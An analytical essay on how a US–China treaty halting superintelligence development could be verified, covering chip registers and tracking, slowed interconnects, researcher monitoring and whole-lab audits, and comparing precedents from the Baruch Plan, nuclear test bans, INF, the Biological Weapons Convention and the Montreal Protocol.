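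An inventory that missed 1% of the world's chips would miss about 200,000. If these were as fast as H100s and ran together, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. Another government would probably notice a single site of that size, but chips spread across smaller sites would be harder to detect.

How much confidence a government needs depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. In the payoff example, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% needed 40% confidence, which these methods could plausibly provide. At a 10% chance, it needed 90% confidence, which Washington would struggle to reach with a million chips in China unaccounted for.

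### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they need. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and repair them later.

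Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips could reach secret sites, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Any they missed would age and wear out. They judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such plants are too big and complex. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need regular access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's.

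Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of AI chips in 2024, but thought governments could set one up in less than a year. Governments could practise verification by enforcing export controls, then use whatever worked to verify a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established way to check where exported chips are, and proposes adding newer methods. For example, officials could ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which would show whether the buyer still had them.

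Chips could eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show how far the chip was from that server. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take two to four years. The main difficulty is security, because a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Telling training from ordinary use

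The draft lets companies keep running existing models, so inspectors at a monitored site have to distinguish that from training, which uses the same basic arithmetic. If inspectors cannot be sure, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, which is safe but would cut off services that people rely on.

Slowing the connections between chips may be the best verification method available now. Large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a few dozen to a few hundred can run a finished model. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that training needs. Scher and Thiergart thought operators could do this within a year using existing equipment, and inspectors would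 not have to read any code. The slow connections might also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and advances in distributed training could make the method ineffective.

Inspectors could also record a site's power use and network traffic while it ran an approved model, and investigate if the pattern later changed. They would need to see the code only while they took the first measurements. They could check more precisely by rerunning samples of the work an operator had declared and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code or the model. The most ambitious idea is to seal each chip in a case with a second, secure processor that monitors or restricts what the chip does. The case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

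| Method | What it relies on | Development time estimated by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and physical counts of chips | Access to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Existing network equipment | Under 1 year |
| Patterns of power use and traffic | Temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | A data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years |
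| Secure processors in tamper-proof cases | New hardware on a large scale | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from late 2024 and assume that somebody does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected their development to take two to five years.

More work on verification is now under way. In July 2026, AI company staff appealed for verification tools. The engineering firm Amodo then published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which describes a pilot system it is building to repeat declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Unlike estimates on paper, these tests should show which methods can survive a determined opponent.

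Whatever the mix of methods, an operator has to account for nearly all of its chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed performs about 10²⁵ operations a month, ten times the draft's limit for a single run. To rule out a banned run in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's work. Over a year, the share would rise to more than 99%, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue later. Inspectors would have less to account for where chips have slow connections, because those chips cannot take part in a large run.

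### Watching researchers

The draft's ban on some kinds of research is harder to check than its limits on chips, because people can develop a new training method without a large data centre. Fairly few people would need watching, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview these people, track where they worked, and place permanent auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembled the banned research.

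The draft would let whistleblowers and their families claim asylum abroad, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation. It also forbids governments to retaliate, but a government running a secret project would have a strong incentive to break that promise, so the offer of asylum probably matters more. Interviews have a similar weakness. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, and few people would report their government while it was listening. Scher and Thiergart had recommended neutral settings and guarantees of safety for interviews.

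Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set them up within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking limits on research, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

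### Auditors now or secure hardware first

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that human auditors could do the monitoring now. They are replying to some sceptics who argue that an agreement has to wait for better hardware, because governments will refuse any monitoring that exposes their secrets and the technology to protect those secrets cannot yet withstand a hostile state. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, and they are defending a slowdown, not MIRI's draft.

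Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the monitoring system exists. Auditors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

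Auditors could also look for the use of existing models to design better ones, which chip measurements would miss. Inside a company, they could see which projects used the most computing power and ask what those projects were for. They could enforce limits on how long AI agents worked unsupervised, or stop agents from launching training runs.

The plan is weaker against a company that deceives its auditors with its government's help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues in which the most rigorous audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Choussat and Khoja would answer that a company could hardly fake its messages, records and daily work at once in front of auditors sitting in the same office.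 That seems right for a large company, because all its staff would have to keep up the pretence.

A government could instead move the forbidden work to a site unknown to auditors. To prevent this, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking. They think officials could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power companies had declared, and also check satellite images and electricity data. Given Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, this is too optimistic, at least for chips sold before any agreement. Tamper-proof hardware would not solve the problem either, because officials could not fit it to chips they had not found.

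The two camps agree more than they seem to. MIRI's draft also begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and would rely less on inspectors as the technology matured. Choussat and Khoja expect a slowdown to give both countries time to develop better tools. Amodo, which builds such tools, wants them used alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. The camps mainly disagree about whether governments would let a rival's auditors in before the hardware could protect their secrets.

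### What inspectors would learn

An inspector who can read a company's code could learn how to build its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can already get most of this information from employees who change jobs and talk, and from spies and hackers. They also compare their auditors to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, though counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to make them.

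Handing over secrets would also give a rival a fuller and more reliable picture than stealing some of them would. The United States has more to lose, since its companies are ahead. During a halt, a better training method would be worth less to a competitor, who could not legally use it on a large model. But if the agreement collapsed, that competitor would resume development with less ground to make up. A government that cheated could also use what its auditors had learned to get more out of its hidden chips.

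Military secrecy is another obstacle to verification. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own data centres well above the 16-chip limit, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow inspections there to rely more on instruments and less on physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair. It would also give the lightest inspections to the sites where a government could most easily hide a project. Scher and Thiergart advise countries to build AI data centres away from military bases so that inspectors never need to enter one, but this helps only if governments do it before they sign.

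Each government would also learn where the other's chips were from the draft's registers, which would be updated at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, though a defence ministry might see the registers as a list of targets.

Under the draft, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and the site would log what they looked at. Both the inspected country and the country requesting a challenge inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But the central technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered. Each government would have its intelligence services assess the results, so information that helped verify the treaty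 would also reach agencies that spy on the other country.

The technical tools now in development could reduce this conflict, because they are meant to prove a narrow claim and reveal nothing else. In Amodo's examples, an operator would show that its chips were only running finished models, or that the model in use had passed certain tests, without disclosing the model itself. Both governments would have to trust the equipment that produced the proof, including every chip inside it. Scher and Thiergart thought that building equipment both sides trusted might take years of joint work, so the two governments would have to begin cooperating on it well before they agreed to a halt.

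## Cold War arms control as a precedent

Advocates of a halt treaty most often cite the Cold War when critics object that Washington and Beijing distrust each other too much to sign one. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held from 1969 to 1979, showed that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. MIRI borrowed several articles in its draft from treaties of that era. Scher, more modestly, thinks these treaties show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, so a halt is not an absurd idea, but he doesn't expect it to be easy.

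The modest claim is clearly true. Whether the precedents support a stronger one depends on what the parties had to give up, and the plan that would have required them to give up the most never became a treaty.

### The Baruch Plan

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and would license and inspect all other atomic work. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

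The proposal would have simplified inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would not have to work out what a national plant was for. Its existence would be an "unambiguous danger signal", as Baruch said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). MIRI's rule that large groups of chips may operate only at monitored sites works the same way.

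Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that every state renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, he wanted governments to consider measures for enforcing the ban only after it was in place.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Controls first, American disarmament last | Ban and disarmament first, controls later | Both sides stop large training runs and declare their chips at the same stage |
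| Inspection | International staff with free access | A committee under the Security Council | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, with some challenge inspections |
| Punishment | No veto | Each state punishes its own offenders, and the Security Council veto stays | Both governments have a veto, but either may act alone |

The two countries disagreed over sequence because they held such different assets. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first, with no American disclosure in return. The United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue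 the game. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

The American military wanted inspections to show how far the Soviet project had got, while Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country at all. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as an existential threat. They describe this as a general obstacle to arms control, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other.

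Much of the public argument was about the veto. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and Gromyko refused to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably strategically worthless, because if the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote. MIRI's draft is in effect consistent with this reasoning, since it keeps the veto but lets either government use force without a vote. This avoids the 1946 dispute, but only by writing the threat of war into the text.

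On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the plan had effectively failed, because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

ControlAI attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, a sacrifice it considers largely symbolic in arms control. That seems wrong about 1946, because Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union stop its bomb project while American scientists knew how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists did not. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States could have rearmed much sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each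 enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to his own bomb. By mid-1946 the American government had lost any hope it had for the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviet side was doing much the same. The United States kept building and testing bombs throughout, and tested one at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

American confidence also played a part. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, and were nearly right. But many policymakers expected a much longer monopoly and saw little reason to bargain it away.

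### Leader and follower, then and now

The United States leads again, but by much less than in 1946, when it had a working atomic weapon and the Soviet Union had none. Today the United States and China both have advanced AI models, and neither has a superintelligence to surrender. The question of who disarms first is therefore easier to settle, because both countries can stop training on the same day.

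Wallace's objection still applies in a milder form. A register of chips would reveal more about China than about the United States, at least at first, because outsiders know less about how many chips China has than about the large data centres that American companies announce. Inspections inside the leading companies would expose more American secrets. A negotiator could trade one kind of access for the other, which Baruch hardly tried to do.

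Both governments may also hold the beliefs that made agreement unattractive in 1946. Stalin thought he could catch up, and he did. McGuire reports in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing thinks it can close the present gap too. An American president who expects to stay ahead and a Chinese leader who expects to catch up would each see a halt as a loss. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been possible in 1946 if the superpowers had been equals, or if policymakers had worried far more about an arms race. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI models than the superpowers were in atomic weapons, though not in computing power. But the danger gave governments a clearer reason to agree in 1946, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, whereas the case for fearing superintelligence still rests mostly on argument.

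### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The first Soviet–American treaty on nuclear weapons limited only their testing. The two countries and Britain opened talks on a complete test ban in Geneva in October 1958 and soon suspended their tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests.

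Underground tests were hard to detect. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. The United States discovered the Soviet test of 1949 this way. An underground explosion produces a tremor, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could identify most explosions above five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists then found that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. They also calculated that a state could weaken the tremor from an explosion, perhaps by a factor of several hundred, by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

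The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, but by early 1963 it had reduced its request to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He believed American officials had hinted that this would be enough, and he felt cheated when President Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven visits were too few.

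A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between seven and three inspections mattered. Suppose instruments record 100 tremors a year that analysts can't explain, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one of the tremors is a secret test, seven visits have a 7% chance of finding it and three visits have a 3% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chance of catching at least one is 53% with seven visits and 27% with three. Inspectors guided by intelligence would do better, but the pattern would hold. A few visits can deter a state that needs to test repeatedly, as weapon designers usually do, but they do little to deter a state that needs only one test.

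A secret AI project might need only one site. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If one hidden data centre were among 100 suspicious buildings, 20 random inspections would have a one in five chance of finding it in the first year. The draft's other checks, especially chip tracking, therefore matter more than the inspections.

In the summer of 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. Their negotiators, meeting in Moscow, then took less than two weeks to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Neither side had to admit inspectors, because each could verify the ban with national technical means, the intelligence tools (such as satellites and seismometers) that a state uses to check compliance without entering the other's territory.

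The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public in many countries. It did little to slow the arms race, because both sides moved their tests underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

An AI treaty on this model would ban only what satellites can see, such as training in very large data centres. The two governments could probably verify such a ban now. But developers would have the same incentive to move to smaller sites and look for methods that need fewer chips. The partial ban of 1963 reduced fallout because it prohibited the tests that caused it. A superintelligence built at a hidden site would be as dangerous as one built at a visible site, so a partial ban would in effect be a form of pacing that could delay superintelligence but not rule it out.

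### Inspectors at the factory gate

The next Soviet–American limits also avoided inspections. Under the interim agreement of 1972, the main SALT limit on offensive weapons, each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines from space. The agreement capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads rose. Better algorithms could undermine a cap on training computation in the same way, and the researchers who develop them are far harder to count than silos.

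Soviet policy on inspection changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared numbers at the start, watched the destruction, and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years they could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, starting at 20 a year and later falling to 10.

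Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, one stage of which looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. The Americans measured the vehicles that came out and could use an X-ray machine to check what was inside a missile's canister. Inspectors at an AI data centre would similarly have to tell training from ordinary use, but software can change what a chip does in seconds, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk had to identify a large object that left through a gate.

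The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 extended these methods to long-range weapons. Each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads by the treaty's counting rules and agreed to cut this to 6,000, carried by no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Both had met the limits by December 2001. The treaty provided for a dozen kinds of inspection. Inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried by looking at its front end, while a cover hid each warhead's design. The two sides also exchanged recordings of the signals their missiles sent during test flights and agreed, with a few exceptions, not to encrypt the signals.

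Gorbachev's acceptance of intrusive inspection of Soviet nuclear forces is the best evidence for the advocates. The Soviet Union had refused such inspection for four decades, and he accepted it within a few years of taking office. He wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West, and he did not share his predecessors' fear of letting foreigners in. New technology explains little of the change. A government's refusal to admit inspectors can evidently end quickly when its leader changes his mind. But a negotiator in 1946 would have had to wait about 40 years for that to happen.

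The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build as many of the missiles prohibited by the treaty as it liked.

### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Governments accepted so little verification partly because the weapons seemed of little use. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, on advice that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them.

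The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which ostensibly did civilian work on drugs and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the real scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

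The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for a halt treaty. Scher's team expects intelligence agencies to notice a large secret AI effort, but the Soviet programme was very large and stayed mostly hidden for more than 15 years. Its buildings looked like ordinary drug factories. A big data centre is easier to spot, but secret research on better algorithms would be more like the Soviet programme, because it would show few outward signs and nearly the same work would be legal for civilian purposes.

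The convention also suggests that the United States might not always be the party asking for inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added them, arguing that visits would expose commercial secrets and biodefence work without catching determined cheats. AI companies could make nearly the same argument about a halt treaty.

Scher cites a different precedent for banning research, the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The Act shows that a democracy can write such a law, but enforcing it can be difficult. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper published similar information.

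### China's record

None of these precedents shows China accepting limits on an important weapon. Its government denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud that protected the nuclear powers' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the following year. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. It joined as one of the five recognised nuclear states, so it gave up no weapons.

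China's record on testing is better, but less clear than it was. Like the United States, it has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and has declared a moratorium. The United States now alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss this, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A global sensor network already operates under the treaty, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. A dispute over a very small explosion would therefore be hard to settle, for much the same reason as in 1963.

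China has consistently refused limits on its arsenal. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon estimates China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump wanted all three countries to accept a cap and said that Xi had responded very positively. In October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of the other two countries' forces, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026)).

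Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association noticed a possible shift in Xi's published remarks, which did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. But on the same day, Trump told an interviewer that China would stop building only if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thought Beijing had avoided committing to a negotiation it considers unfair (Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*).

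China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, for the first time in nearly five years, but Beijing suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, Feng (2026) argues that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions on other subjects. A halt treaty would be more vulnerable to this tactic than most agreements because it would need constant cooperation between American and Chinese officials.

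If Beijing applied its nuclear reasoning to AI, it would refuse to stop while behind. McGuire, who handled arms control with Russia at the State Department and later AI policy towards China at the White House, expects this. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet decline. The comparison is inexact because China can build more warheads for years without the United States pulling further ahead, so it loses little by delaying an agreement. In AI, a country that is behind and refuses to stop may fall further behind.

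McGuire also overstates China's refusal of substantive arms control. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since admitted hundreds of routine inspections. The convention's rules are the same for every party, and its inspectors work for an international body. Beijing might find MIRI's draft easier to accept if neutral inspectors approved training runs, instead of the paired American and Chinese inspectors the draft requires.

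### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits.

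When the treaty lapsed, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, saw little agreement about what a successor might contain. By August the six months had passed without a dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. The Shenzhen statement set no limits either, so for the first time since 1972 no agreement caps the two largest arsenals.

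Advocates can fairly reply that more than half a century of limits is a good record for two rivals. But the lapse weakens their case in one respect, since the American government that would have to negotiate a halt let working limits expire, partly because it wanted a third country included. A similar demand could delay an AI agreement if Washington or Beijing insisted that every other state with advanced chips join before either of them stopped.

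### Whether a crisis has to come first

McGuire argues that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and the test ban. He thinks that fear had given American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility, and that China's leaders have never had a comparable experience.

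The history of the test ban supports him more strongly than the dates alone do. In August 1962 the Soviet Union rejected a British and American offer of a treaty very like the one all three governments signed a year later. The technical problem was the same in both years, but in between came the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow's relations with Beijing were breaking down over the test ban and other issues. The crisis very likely contributed to the Soviet change of position.

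But it was not the only thing that mattered. Negotiators had spent four years finding out which tests they could detect, so when their leaders wanted an agreement, a text was almost ready. This is a better argument for drafting a halt treaty now than the hope that politics will change. The Antarctic Treaty is an earlier exception to McGuire's rule. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed it in 1959. It prohibits military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each original party inspect any site there at any time. Neither superpower had much to lose in Antarctica, so rivals may not need a scare to give up something they hardly want.

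Later treaties are harder to interpret. No single crisis led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty followed a very tense period in the early 1980s, but Gorbachev's coming to power probably mattered more. All of these negotiators remembered the Cuban Missile Crisis, so we cannot know what they would have agreed to without it.

A crisis can also push governments away from arms control. After the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force, partly so that it would never have to back down again. China has also had a nuclear scare, despite what McGuire says. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, Moscow hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack. Mao responded by preparing for war and then improving relations with Washington, not by pursuing arms control. A country that comes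 out of a crisis feeling weak may decide it needs more of the dangerous technology.

Governments might learn less from an AI crisis than they did from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew exactly what they feared and who could stop it. If an AI system caused a disaster, each government might blame the company that built it or decide that better engineering would prevent another. A government might even see a disaster in the other country as an opportunity.

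### Giving up a weapon that nobody has

The other main objection is that these treaties capped weapons both sides already had in large numbers. After destroying 846 missiles, the United States could still devastate the Soviet Union. A halt treaty would deny both governments something new and possibly decisive.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can survive an attack and retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which the value of AI does. This difference affects verification as well as willingness to sign. Had Russia hidden 100 extra warheads under New START, it would have exceeded the limit by about 6% and had no real hope of winning a war with them. A state that secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a decisive advantage, so its rival could tolerate far less uncertainty about compliance than the nuclear treaties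 left.

States have sometimes renounced weapons they did not have, as most parties to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did. In return, the nuclear states promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes. Many of those countries also had a nuclear ally to protect them, or a powerful one pressing them to sign. No one can protect or press the United States and China in that way.

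The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a closer match. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build missile defences covering their whole territory. Neither had such a defence yet, and one that worked would have given its owner a decisive advantage, the ability to attack without fear of retaliation. Each government preferred that neither side have one. The treaty also banned the large radars such a defence would need, except in certain locations. Building these radars was an early and visible step towards a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke this rule. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. MIRI's proposed limits on large data centres similarly target an early and visible step towards superintelligence.

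The treaty lasted 30 years, partly because few experts on either side thought a full shield would work. The United States withdrew once its government wanted a limited defence and believed it could build one. A similar agreement on superintelligence would be under greater strain, because AI companies tell both governments that superintelligence is achievable and that its builders will be able to control it. Scher also points out that governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies are developing AI, and that the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous. But if leaders accepted the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, they would be giving up less than their predecessors did in 1972.

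## The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test of whether a treaty can overcome industry lobbying than the Cold War treaties, because it controls chemicals made by private companies rather than weapons owned by governments. The largest of these companies resisted regulation for more than a decade before supporting it. China also refused to join the Protocol at first, but later joined.

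The main chemicals the Montreal Protocol restricted were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew bubbles into plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer reaches the ground. The US Senate approved the Protocol 83 to 0, six months after the signing, and every country has since ratified it.

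### How DuPont changed sides

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other producers responded by paying for several years of research and asking Congress and regulators to wait for the results. DuPont warned that CFCs supported $8 billion of business a year and 200,000 American jobs, and it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

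Consumers turned against CFCs faster than Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European producers kept selling them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for over a decade. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to found a trade association to oppose them. DuPont hardly needed the association, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from as much as 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

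In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began calculating the effects of rising CFC production, and they found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if somebody provided the incentive, which undercut the industry's argument that the world could not do without CFCs.

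Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests mattered as well as the science. CFCs earned little by then, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. If substitutes replaced only 40% of the old volume, revenue at those prices would still be two to four times as high. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted to prevent them, and it preferred a treaty, which would bind its European rivals too. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), suggesting that the expiry of the CFC patents was another motive. DuPont officials denied that this had influenced them.

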